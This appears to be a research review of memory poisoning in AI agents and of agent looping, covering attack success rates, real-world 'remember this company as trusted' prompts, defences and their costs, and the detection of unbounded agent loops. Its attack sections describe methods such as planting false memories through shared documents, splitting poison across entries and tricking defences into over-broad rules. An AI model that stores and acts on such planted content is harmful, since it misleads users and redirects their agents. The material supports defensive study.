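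*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured the three stages separately on six models released in 2026. In the tests, the user shared a document containing text designed to make the assistant store a false memory about the user. There were 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to change how the assistant talked, for example by making it favour a brand, and in the other 200, what an agent did with its tools. The attacker's text was a reusable template that had been improved by an automated search.

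When the model controlled its own memory, the attack's success rate at writing poisoned content depended heavily on the model. It ranged from 64.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% for GPT-5.5 for memories about conversation, and from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.0% for GPT-5.4 for memories about actions. An older, simpler attack succeeded only 4.2% of the time on GPT-5.5's conversation memories, so testing with that attack alone would have made the model seem much less vulnerable.

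For the later stages, the researchers placed the false memories among harmless ones and started a new session. A separate model that managed the memory retrieved the false memory in 90–98% of cases when the user's request was related to it, and in 3–18% when it was not. When the context of the model doing the task contained a related false memory about actions, that model acted as the attacker wanted in 60–89% of cases.

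With all three stages combined, the attack worked in 41–74% of related conversations and 3–66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model, but in at most 5% of unrelated ones. The wide range for agent tasks comes mainly from the writing stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored false memories about actions, but it followed them 60% of the time once they were stored. A model that rarely stores false memories may therefore offer little protection if the poison enters memory another way, such as through another agent.

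The program around the model also affected the results. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools the way Claude's or Gemini's products do. They also repeated 25 of the successful attacks by hand on public websites, and 24 worked on both ChatGPT and Claude. Because they chose attacks that had already worked, this shows that the weakness exists in real products but not how often such attacks succeed.

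### What makes an agent easy to poison

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways in which agents write to memory:

- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to remember something, whoever wrote it.
- Standing instructions tell the agent to save anything important, and the model decides what that is.
- The host compresses a long history and saves the summary, which may mix trusted and untrusted material.
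- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including any step that an attacker suggested.

Some agents also refine their procedures with use. Each run that finishes without an error counts as confirmation of the procedure, so a planted step can become more established over time.

MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks, tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using gpt-oss-120b. The attack success rate, which measures only whether the poison got into memory, was 34% for OpenClaw and 67% for HERMES. Of the poisoned entries, 17% influenced a later session in OpenClaw and 65% in HERMES.

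Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' design, because both ran the same model. HERMES saves more freely and automatically loads its stored memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to. The difference in what they saved was especially large for false facts that contained no instruction, of which OpenClaw saved 8% and HERMES 65%. The features that help an agent learn from experience also make it easier to poison. These rates might differ for other models. Also, in the email, chat and web tests, the researchers gave the model the attacker's text directly, labelled as external data, rather than through a tool.

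The same study tested whether defences against ordinary prompt injection also work for memory. The best of the four, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to look for injected instructions. It caught 68% of the memory attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. DataFilter, another of the four, caught 23% of the memory attacks and wrongly flagged 53% of harmless texts. Retraining or adapting three of the defences for memory attacks improved two of them modestly but did not improve PromptArmor.

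### What Microsoft found in use

Microsoft's security researchers reported in February 2026 that companies were already trying to plant memories in other people's AI assistants. Over 60 days, they examined links to these assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts designed to do this, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The links were usually behind a button offering to summarise a page. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled request that also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

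The companies were real businesses looking for publicity, and some used free tools made for the purpose. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes. It reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked on its own Copilot. The method differs from the attacks in the studies above because the planted request arrives as the user's own message. A defence that treats web pages and emails as untrusted but user messages as trusted would let it through.

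### Screening entries at the writing stage

The simplest memory defence checks each entry before storing it. Karunanidhi, who developed an open-source memory system called Aegis, tested its screening on the false notes described earlier. The screen looks for secrets, suspicious patterns and injected commands, and can also use a language model to judge entries. It caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, but rejected none of the 360 false notes. A false statement about how many playlists a user has looks exactly like a true one, so a screen could tell them apart only if it already had the correct number.

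A screen can do better if it compares a new entry with what the agent already knows. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve defences on ten models with 1,227 cases. Without a defence, poisoned memories changed the agent's behaviour in 63% of cases. Checking each new entry for consistency with the rest reduced this to 20%, and combining several defences reduced it to 11%. Accuracy on clean tasks stayed within a percentage point of its original 94%.

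The consistency check worked best on a single false entry, where it cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 5%. The attack still succeeded in 23% of cases when the attacker split the false content over several entries that each looked harmless, and in 28% when an entry did nothing until a particular kind of task came up. A check at the writing stage examines each entry alone, before anyone knows which other entries it will be combined with or what the user will ask.

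Another approach is to tell the model not to store memories based solely on outside documents. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a plain instruction barely helped GPT-5.5, which still stored 95% of the false memories about conversation. A version refined by automated search reduced this to 1%. When the researchers let the attack adapt to the defence, the rate rose to 15%, and on Kimi K2.6 it rose from 6% to 65%. With the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none of the false memories, even under the adaptive attack.

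In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) propose a more structured policy. They first attacked five memory systems with emails and calendar invitations. Across four models, about 98% of the attacks got into memory and about 60% later changed what the agent did. In their defence, AM-Sentry, a language model scores each possible memory and a fixed program then decides whether to store it. The strictest version uses seven criteria, including the source, any conflict with other memories, and whether the entry could redirect the agent's actions. A second model checks whether the attacker has misled the first.

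The loosest version of AM-Sentry checks only whether a memory would be useful, and it let most attacks through on three of the four models. The strictest version let through 15% of attacks on those three but 77% on the small Llama 3.1 8B, which had trouble with the scoring format. AM-Sentry depends on how well the model judges memories, so it protects agents with the weakest models least.

### The calibration problem

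A defence that scores memory entries for trust stores only those that score at or above a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more poisoned entries, but also more genuine ones. The defence works well only if the two groups have clearly different scores.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues ran the same trust-scoring defence with two models, and it failed in opposite ways. With GPT-4o-mini, all 23 entries that reached the scoring stage scored 0.4 or less. The defence rejected them all, including legitimate entries, so it kept poisoned content out only by leaving the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence rejected 69 of 151 entries and stored the other 82, each with a perfect score of 1.0, although 54 of them were poisoned.

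Changing the threshold would not have helped in the second run. The 54 poisoned entries and the 28 legitimate ones had the same score, so any θ that admitted one group would have admitted the other. The defence also had a second filter, which rechecked scores at retrieval and gradually lowered those of old entries, but in a simulation it removed none of the 82. The score reflected the model's confidence in an entry, and the attacker's entries came with plausible justifications. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* reports the same weakness in trust scores based on content, since a confidently worded injection earns high trust. The paper proposes capping the score according to the entry's source.

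Attackers can also exploit a defence by making it too strict. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a defence that writes new rules based on real attacks. An attacker can stage an attack that leads the defence to write an overly broad rule. The rule still blocks the original attack, but it also blocks legitimate work in later sessions. The attacker never edits the defence's memory directly, because the defence adds the harmful rule itself.

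### Weighting and filtering at retrieval

If a screen can't recognise a false statement, the memory system can still give less weight to notes from less trusted sources. Aegis does this by adding a trust term to its ranking. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score of a note is

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

where trust is 0 for notes from web pages and other outside sources, and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. A note from outside therefore outranks one from the user only if its advantage in similarity is greater than 0.7 × wₜ / wₛ.

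With Aegis's original weights, wₛ = 0.60 and wₜ = 0.15, this margin is 0.175. The false notes were worded so similarly to the questions that they had an advantage of 0.32, so they still ranked higher. Accuracy was 32% with the weighting and 30% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the margin to 0.544 and accuracy under attack to 48%. But the new weights hid nearly everything from outside sources, true or false. In a test with no attack, Karunanidhi labelled the genuine answers as coming from outside, and accuracy fell from 86% to 4% because the system retrieved none of them. For the scheduling agent, a weighting strong enough to hide the newsletter's claim about the café could also hide what it had learned from Dana's email.

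Choosing a weight raises the same calibration problem as choosing a threshold. Karunanidhi tested only two settings but argues that no setting between them would work, because the advantage an attacker can gain through wording is about as large as the normal spread of similarity scores. Karunanidhi proposes, but has not built, a limit on how much of the retrieved material may come from untrusted sources. Such a limit would keep poison from filling the context without excluding outside notes completely.

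A system can also inspect the notes it retrieves and drop suspicious ones. AM-Sentry's retrieval screen asks a language model whether each note is relevant to the request, gives orders, contradicts trusted notes, or makes unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. Combined with the strictest writing policy, the screen reduced the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour to under 12% on average for three models and to 20% for Llama. The screen thus made up for much of what Llama had let into memory. Torres and colleagues set the weights in their scoring formulas by intuition and did not test attackers who knew about the defence. Adaptation helped the attacks in *Hidden in Memory* considerably, so these figures are probably too favourable.

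### Checks before the agent acts

A check just before an action can use information that neither earlier stage had, because the agent has by then decided what to do. The host or another model can compare the planned action with a source outside memory. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues propose this kind of comparison for the writing stage. If a new entry claims that one patient's data has moved to another patient's file, then before storing the entry, the defence should confirm the claim in a database that nobody can alter. The agent could make the same comparison just before it opens a patient's file. The scheduling agent could ask the user about the Harbour Café before booking a table.

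A-MemGuard, a defence from 2025, compares the reasoning that different memories lead to and looks for any that disagrees with the rest. Torres and colleagues object that this does not suit memories of plain facts, which contain no reasoning to compare. There is little evidence on checks made at this stage, after retrieval and before the agent acts. AM-Sentry does not go beyond retrieval, and the main study of the downsides of memory defences left out checks before action.

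### What the defences cost in ordinary use

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so a defence mostly processes content that contains no attack. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four simple defences on five long conversations that contained no attacks, asked 255 questions about them, and repeated everything three times. The model, memory system and questions stayed the same, and only the defence changed.

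| Defence | Stage | Harmless items it blocked | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for known injection phrases | Writing | 0% of messages | 0% |
| Check that the user is the source | Writing | 0% of messages | 0% |
| Language model looks for anomalies | Writing | 0.4% of messages | 1.5% |
| Language model judges retrieved notes | Retrieval | 2.2% of judgements | 3.0% |
| All four together | Both | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of judgements | 4.5% |

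None of the defences measurably reduced answer accuracy, but the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points, since the margins of error ranged from 2.4 to 4.6 points. An earlier version of the study had reported that the retrieval filter reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that the defended and undefended agents had used different models to answer, which accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. When both used the same model, the agent with the filter scored 0.6 points higher, well within the margin of error.

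The retrieval filter still withheld a lot of harmless material. It removed at least one stored note for 14.9% of the questions. An outside annotator reviewed 50 of the removals, and Bhowmik settled four uncertain cases. The note's content justified only two of the 50 removals. Of the other 48, 26 removed a note relevant to the question, though only three of those turned a right answer into a wrong one. The filter classified each short note without the question or the note's original conversation, and it could reject the same note every time the system retrieved it. Bhowmik suggests giving the filter both, which would use more tokens.

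Torres and colleagues also found only a small drop in performance. With the strictest policy or the retrieval screen, some models' answers matched the reference answers slightly less well, with scores falling by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The small drops in both studies depend on the test conditions. Bhowmik's check on the source could never reject anything, because the test treated every message as the user's own, and Bhowmik did not measure how well any of the four defences stops an attack. Karunanidhi's second weighting shows how much performance can fall when a defence is strict and the useful information comes from outside.

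## How do an agent's own errors make it repeat itself?

An agent can also poison its own context by writing a false plan, summary or note. It may then pursue a goal it cannot reach or repeatedly make the same tool call.

### An impossible goal in a Pokémon game

The agent in Google's Gemini 2.5 report was playing Pokémon Blue, in which a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes the guard wants tea, an item that does not exist in the original. Gemini concluded several times that it needed the tea, and the agent spent many hours trying to find it.

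The model had probably learned about the tea from texts about the remakes, so the mistake started outside the context. It lasted because it was in the goals and summary that the agent read at every step. A failed search rules out only one building, so the sensible next step, given the goal, is to search another. Each new summary could also carry the false goal over from the last.

For a second run, the developer told the model to play as if it knew nothing about the game. The agent then avoided several errors of this kind, although the instruction may also have kept it from using helpful knowledge. Google also observed that once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. This evidence comes from one agent playing one game, so it shows that self-inflicted poisoning can do serious harm but not how common it is.

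An agent can also be wrong about what just happened. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) had OpenAI's o1 model direct a robot arm to open a mechanical puzzle. Even when the host gave the model an exact written description of the puzzle's state, it misjudged the result of its last move in about 5% of steps.

### Do visible errors make new ones likelier?

The false goal in the Pokémon game did harm through its content. Past errors might also do harm just by being visible to the model. A language model continues the text it receives, and a plausible continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning and tests it with a simple task, in which the model looks up numbers and keeps a running total over many turns. The researchers varied the number of errors in the model's earlier answers, then measured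 its accuracy on a later turn. The model was less accurate when the history contained more errors. Since the researchers controlled the history, the errors must have caused the drop. Larger models were no less prone to the effect, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected.

Prompting a model to check its own work did not fully remove the effect. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context worked better. The models stayed accurate for longer, and a shorter window helped more. But this remedy suits the task unusually well, because a model needs only the previous total to update a running total and so loses nothing when the host removes older turns.

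*TIDE* (2026), a study of how agents improve or stagnate as they work, found that whether an agent does better without its history depends on the task. The study ran the same agents with and without their history and scored them from 0 to 100 on both success and speed. In FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes and always receives the full state of the game, several models did better without their history. Phi-4-reasoning scored 48.8 with it and about 71 without it. In the household game ALFWorld, where the agent has to remember what it found in other rooms, nearly every model scored about zero without its history.

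Most long tasks resemble ALFWorld in this respect, so hiding the history is seldom a remedy.

### What counts as a repeated call

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that redo work they have already done. In one example, an agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid, using one tool to find the next unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. In one run, the search returned the server at (3, 0), but the agent did not mark it. The agent later ran the same search twice more and got (3, 0) both times, because the server was still unmarked. It eventually marked the server.

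The researchers detect such repeats with a simple rule. Let aₜ be the tool call at step t, after removing differences in spacing and in the order of inputs, and let oₜ be the result. The signature of the step is

xₜ = (aₜ, oₜ)

and step t is a repeated call if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i. Both parts have to match exactly. If the scheduling agent reads Thursday's calendar again and finds a new appointment there, the second reading does not count.

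Most of the tests used CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. The host stopped every run after 30 rounds, so no loop could continue indefinitely. Chen and colleagues define the loop rate as the share of runs with at least one repeated call. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had a loop rate of 29.0% with its full history in the context. The rate rose to 57.3% when the host summarised older messages each time the history passed 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% when the threshold was 2,048 tokens.

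Compression had the same effect on several other models. On the tasks long enough to trigger it, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate went from 33.1% to 61.9%. Llama 3.1 8B's rate barely changed, from 44.0% to 43.7%. The thresholds in these tests are very low (1,400 tokens for the Gemini models), and current agents usually compress much longer histories, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

Compression increased exact repeats far more than looser kinds of repetition. For Qwen3-8B, exact repeats rose from 6.6% of all actions to 24.8%. Near-duplicates, such as a search with slightly different inputs, became less common. When the agent had its full history, near-duplicates were also more frequent in tasks it solved than in tasks it failed, which suggests that many were ordinary exploration.

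### What the missing record explains

Compression might cause repeats by removing the evidence that the agent has already made a call. To test this, Chen and colleagues took 300 points from compressed runs and prepared two versions of the context at each, identical except that one left out the agent's most recent call and its result. They then sampled Qwen3-8B's next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record present and in 48.8% without it, so the missing record must account for the gap.

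The wording of the record mattered little. At 150 points where an agent had repeated itself, the model made the same call again in 15.3% of samples when it had the original record, 17.6% when it had only a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 43.3% when it had neither. A note that a call was planned but not yet made had no effect. The model evidently took the record to mean that the work was done, rather than just reacting to a mention of the call.

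Chen and colleagues tried listing every call the agent had made in its summaries, but this barely helped. The loop rate was 57.3% with ordinary summaries, 52.0% with summaries that included a trace of past actions, and 62.7% with summaries that included a ledger of attempted actions. They ran each format only once, on 300 tasks, so these small differences may be due to chance.

A lost record of earlier calls explains only some of the repeats. In 25.2% of the compressed runs, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word, close to the 29.0% for agents with their full history. In another 32.1% of the compressed runs, the host had already summarised every call that the agent went on to repeat. Compression thus added to the repeats that occurred even with a full history.

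It may seem odd that a model would repeat a call that is plainly visible when a visible record has such a strong effect on it. But a run has many steps, and small risks accumulate. If the chance of a repeat were 3.3% at each of 15 independent steps, then

1 − (1 − 0.033)¹⁵ ≈ 0.40

so about 40% of runs would contain at least one. The record also loses some of its influence with time. In a separate test, the model repeated a call in 4.9% of samples immediately after making it, but in 16.5% once more history had built up.

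### Do repeated calls make tasks fail?

In all six Qwen and Gemini models that Chen and colleagues compared, runs with repeated tool calls failed more often than runs without them. On average, 59.5% of runs with repeats failed, compared with 33.4% of the others. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. Qwen3-8B's runs with repeats contained 6.5 repeated calls on average and used 11,000 more tokens than its other runs.

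This is a correlation, and task difficulty could explain much of it. A hard task takes more steps, which gives the agent more chances to repeat itself, and it is also more likely to fail even without repetition. Repeated calls surely do some damage when the number of rounds is limited, since each one leaves fewer rounds for useful work, but the correlation doesn't show how many of the failed runs would have succeeded without them.

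A better test is to change how often the agent repeats itself and see whether its success rate changes too. For Qwen3-8B, a training method described below removed most of the repeats but barely changed the success rate. In another trial, making the model's choice of words more random raised its success rate from 25.1% to 29.3%, even though the loop rate also rose, to 63.3%. For this model, repeated calls look more like a symptom of being stuck than the main reason for failure, but larger models gave a different result.

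### Training on the agent's own recoveries

An agent that repeats itself often recovers later in the same run, as the server-counting agent did. DeLoop, the training method the paper is named after, uses these recoveries as training examples. For each repeated call, it takes the context just before the call (x), the repeated call (y⁻), and the first later action that is neither a repeat nor the same call (y⁺). In the server example, y⁻ is the pointless search and y⁺ is marking the server as visited. The method builds these pairs from the log alone, without a person or another model judging whether y⁺ was a good move. It can also use failed runs, which supplied 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B.

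The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, a standard method for making one output more likely relative to another. It minimises the loss

L = −log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where π₀ gives probabilities under the original model and π under the model in training. Each fraction is therefore the factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability of an action. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.05, controls how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. The loss falls when the recovery gains probability relative to the repeat.

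The table compares agents with their full history, agents with compression, and agents with compression after DeLoop training.

| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, compressed | Loop rate, after DeLoop | Success, full history | Success, compressed | Success, after DeLoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0% | 43.7% | 2.0% | 17.5% | 17.8% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% | 6.1% | 31.7% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
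| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% | 12.3% | 54.0% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 37.7% | 44.8% |

The two larger models regained most of the success they had lost to compression. Repeated calls probably caused some of their failures, although the training may also have helped in other ways. Both halves of each pair mattered, since training Qwen3-8B only to imitate the recoveries still left it with a loop rate of 37.7%. Training on pairs of random actions from its own runs did not reliably reduce repeats, and longer training on them made things worse.

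Qwen3-8B also finished sooner, averaging 4.7 steps per task instead of 15. This complicates the result, because an agent that stops early has little chance to repeat itself. Chen and colleagues show that if every action after compression has at least a probability δ of being a repeat, and the agent makes at most ε repeated calls per task on average, then it takes at most ε/δ actions after compression on average. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.4, the limit is two actions. An agent that cannot tell new work from old can therefore avoid repeats only by doing less. One variant of the training cut the loop rate to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and its success rate fell to 19.3%.

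The main version shortened runs and also made the agent repeat itself less at the same stage of a run. Between the fifth and ninth steps, for example, repeats fell from 22.3% of actions to 4.1%. On the 164 tasks that the trained agent answered within four steps on average, both agents were right 30.1% of the time, but the trained agent took an average of 2.7 steps and the untrained agent took 13.

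Even so, the small model, Qwen3-8B, did not learn to recover the way its training examples showed. At points where an untrained agent had repeated itself, it chose the recorded recovery about as often after training (19.2%) as before (20.8%). But it submitted an answer far more often, with the rate rising from 3.6% to 24.0%. Training mostly reduced this model's unhelpful steps.

A version trained on extra pairs from other kinds of task transferred to other environments with mixed results. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, it lowered Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 22.4% to 1.2% without reducing accuracy. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, the loop rate fell only from 96.5% to 83.5%, and the success rate fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

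### Why blocking duplicates does not change the model's choices

A host can prevent exact repeats without training. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refused any call identical to an earlier one and returned the earlier result with a warning. Counting only the calls the host ran, the blocker did as well as DeLoop, with a loop rate of 5.7%.

But in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without it. The host acts only after the model has written the call, so the blocker avoids running the tool but not running the model. The agent used 24,900 tokens per task with the blocker and 23,900 without it, and its success hardly changed. The warning evidently did not help it choose a better next step. A reminder that appeared when the agent seemed stuck did not help either, and the loop rate with it was 58.7%.

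DeLoop reduced the share of tasks with a proposed duplicate to 13.6% and roughly halved token use. With both measures, the agent ran a repeated call in only 1.3% of tasks. Blockers and similar detectors are common in agent products, where they also have to handle inexact repeats.

### Do stronger models repeat themselves less?

A stronger model might start repeating itself less often, or it might be better at stopping once it has started. Three benchmarks provide evidence on this, but each defines repetition differently, so their figures can't be compared with one another or with DeLoop's.

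*TIDE* looks for cycles, in which the agent leaves a state and later returns to it. One cycle may be harmless, so the benchmark counts an action as looping only if the agent immediately goes through the same cycle again. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that count as looping. It was close to zero for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five main environments. In the online shopping simulation WebShop, it fell from 36.7% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 5.7% for the 30-billion-parameter version.

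The paper concludes that larger models in a family consistently loop less, but in FrozenLake the larger Qwen3 model had a higher ratio than the smaller one, 37.7% against 32.0%. Extra reasoning did not always reduce looping either. In WebShop, the ratio was 2.6% for Phi-4 and 35.7% for the version trained to reason at length.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen looped more. GPT-4o, paired with a smaller model to locate buttons and other items on the screen, had a loop ratio of 36.8% on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 1.4% on OSWorld but 21.6% on a similar benchmark for Windows. For most of the agents examined on OSWorld, about half of the looping actions were clicks. An agent may repeat itself even with the right plan if it keeps missing a button.

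*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models loop and how often they recover. The model must get from one Wikipedia page to another by choosing links, within 30 steps. A game contains a loop if the model visits any page twice. This definition is broad, since going back can be a sensible way out of a dead end.

Gemini 3 looped in 13% of easy games and still won 62% of those. In hard games, where even the shortest route takes seven or eight links, it looped 86% of the time and won only 10% of the games in which it looped. It won every hard game in which it did not loop. Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 92% of hard games. The paper gives two figures for its win rate in those games, 1% and 12%, but only the second is compatible with Claude's overall success rate of 18%.

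Models with similar loop rates can differ in how well they recover. On games of medium difficulty, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped 73% of the time, but Kimi K2 won 29% of those games and Llama won 17%. Across all models, a loop rate ten percentage points higher was associated with a success rate about ten points lower. As with DeLoop, difficulty may explain both the looping and the losses, because a model that struggles to find a route is likely both to revisit pages and to lose.

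The researchers also read the written reasoning from 18 games by Gemini 3 and 18 by Claude Opus 4.5. In nearly every game with a loop, the model wrote that it had been on the page before, and it often continued anyway. In one game, Gemini spent most of its turns from the eighth onward going back and forth between the pages for Bawal and Rewari, two towns in India. In another, it twice went from the Parthenon page to the Athens page for much the same reasons. At step 26 it wrote that it was in a loop, chose Ephesus instead, and went on to win. Evidently, noticing the repetition doesn't end a loop unless the model also finds another plan.

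*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested recovery separately by giving different models the same history. It froze agents' runs at critical moments, some after the agent had been repeating itself, and asked each model for the next action. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether that action contradicted the context. After a repetitive history, the judge found a clear contradiction in 35.1% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 31.2% for Qwen2.5-72B, so a tenfold increase in size made little difference. The rate was 22.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but 32.5% for the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures are rough, because the judge agreed with human annotators only about three quarters of the time.

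The best models clearly loop less on tasks that are easy for them. On hard tasks they still loop often and seldom recover, at least up to the models of early 2026. Newer models have since replaced those, and it might take harder tasks to make them loop the same way.

### Possible causes

Yao and colleagues noticed that the first ReAct agents repeated themselves, and suspected that the cause was how the model chose each next word. It always took the most likely one, which tends to produce the same output from similar input. DeLoop's tests are evidence against this being the main cause in Qwen3-8B. Choosing words more randomly raised the loop rate, and so did penalizing words the model had already used.

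Repetition may also reinforce itself, since another identical call is a natural continuation of a context that already contains several. The Pokémon agent's tendency to copy from a long history fits this account, as does the finding that visible errors lead to further errors. Self-reinforcement may explain why a loop continues, but it does not explain how the first repeat starts. Removing the record of a call made Qwen3-8B far more likely to repeat it, whereas a model that simply copied what it saw should have become less likely to do so.

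The environment can contribute to repetition by giving the agent nothing new to react to. In a simulated version of their puzzle, Zenkri and Brock had GPT-4o move four interlocking parts and sometimes gave it a false report of whether a move had worked. With accurate reports, it solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it succeeded almost three times as often, and the share of trials with repeated sequences of moves fell by about a quarter. Performance worsened again when more of the reports were false. Zenkri and Brock suggest that when a part will not move, an accurate report shows the model the same state as before, which gives it no reason to try something else. GPT-4o is an old model, and varied guesses may be enough to solve a puzzle with only four parts. False feedback would also be a poor remedy for an agent whose mistakes have consequences.

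*TIDE* attributes loops largely to overconfidence. The paper measured the entropy of each action, which is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one choice. Entropy was much lower during loops than at other times, so the models were repeating actions to which they gave a high probability. But low entropy could be a result of the loop rather than its cause, since repetition may make the next repeat more predictable. To settle this, researchers would have to check whether entropy is already low before the first repeat.

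Models might also repeat an action because it is easier than the one that would make progress. If a model has not learned the right step well, it spreads its probability over many versions of that step, and a familiar action can be more probable than any one of them. There is little direct evidence for this. The server example does not support it, because marking a server was no harder than searching for one. At 250 points where an agent had repeated itself, Chen and colleagues compared the probability that untrained Qwen3-8B gave to the repeated call with the probability it gave to the later recovery. The recovery was more likely at 49.6% of the points, so the model showed no general preference for the repeat. The researchers did not separate easy recoveries from hard ones, so their result does not show whether the model prefers to repeat itself when the recovery is hard.

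## Why do some agent programs have no effective stopping point?

An agent that repeats itself does limited damage if the host cuts it off after a set number of rounds, as in the DeLoop tests. Some agent programs have no such limit. Their loops can usually end, but only if the model, a tool or another agent returns a particular kind of response, which may never happen.

### An exit that depends on the model

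Hou and colleagues give an example from Bisheng, an open-source project that can call models from the Chinese company Moonshot. The program sends the message history to the model and reads a label in the response that gives the reason the model stopped. If the reason is a tool call, or if the label is missing, the program calls the model again. Any other label ends the loop. If the model requested a web search, the program adds the request and a tool message to the history before calling it again.

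If the model searches twice and then writes an answer, the loop ends after three calls. If the model keeps requesting searches, the program keeps calling it, because the code sets no maximum number of searches and no time limit. Each round also costs more than the last, since the history is longer. If the history starts with h tokens and every round adds d, then n calls send the model a total of

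nh + d·n(n − 1)/2

tokens. With h = 2,000 and d = 1,000, ten calls send 65,000 tokens and a hundred calls send 5.15 million, about eighty times as many.

The "break" statement in the Python code ends only the inner loop, which goes through the tools requested in a single response. As written, if the model requests only some other tool, the program adds nothing to the history and calls the model again with the same text.

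### Limits that do not cover the cycle

A program can also have a limit and still run indefinitely. Suppose one agent writes a report in at most ten turns, and a second model then grades the report and sends it back if it is not good enough. Every attempt obeys the limit. But if there are k attempts, the number of model calls can reach

k × (10 + 1)

and the program sets no limit on k. After 50 rejections it could have made 550 calls. To stop this cycle, the developer would have to limit the number of attempts or set one budget for the writer and the grader together.

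A limit can fail because it is set too far outside the loop, as well as too far inside it. In Bisheng, the rest of the program treats the whole Moonshot function as a single model call. If a developer allowed the agent ten model calls and counted them outside that function, an endless series of searches would count as one call. Hou and colleagues therefore consider a limit effective only if it constrains the entire repeating path. The main agent frameworks all offer limits, but developers can leave them out, switch them off or attach them to the wrong part of the program.

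A program that appears to have no limit may have one somewhere else. *λ_A* (2026), a paper on formal checks for agent programs, examined 663 agent configuration files from GitHub and found six other ways the agents might stop. In 86 files, the developer had capped the number of iterations. Other agents relied on code inside the framework to detect that the task was complete, or on a particular phrase in the model's output. Relying on a phrase does not guarantee that the agent will stop, since the model may never write it. The paper treats a configuration as a genuine risk when every branch leads back to the start and it has none of these mechanisms.

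### How IAL-Scan finds unbounded loops

IAL-Scan, the analyser that Hou and colleagues built, reads a project's code without running it. It works in five steps:

1. It translates the project into a common description of its parts, such as loops, model calls, tool calls, additions to a history, and limits. Frameworks often hide these parts. A developer may register a tool in one file, for example, and the framework then calls it repeatedly with no loop visible in the developer's own code.
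2. It draws a graph that connects each part to the parts that can run after it, and looks for groups in which every part can lead back to every other. Each group is a possible cycle. The analyser ignores exits at this stage, because a path with an exit can still repeat.
3. It checks what the cycle repeats. It keeps the cycle if an agent can reach it and if it contains agent actions, costly calls or a growing history. It drops ordinary loops, such as those that read a long list page by page.
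4. It identifies what decides whether the cycle continues. This may be a fixed counter, the model's output, a tool's result, an error or something outside the program.
5. It looks for a limit and tests whether the limit covers the cycle. A limit that someone has disabled, or that the repeated path bypasses, does not count.

In Bisheng, IAL-Scan finds a cycle from the model call to the history and back. It reports the cycle because each pass repeats a costly call, the model's label determines whether the cycle continues, and no limit applies to it.

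A language model, GPT-5.5, then examines the code relevant to each ambiguous case. It can remove cases from the list but cannot add any. This filter reduced the number of cases people had to review from 340 to 74.

### What the analyser found

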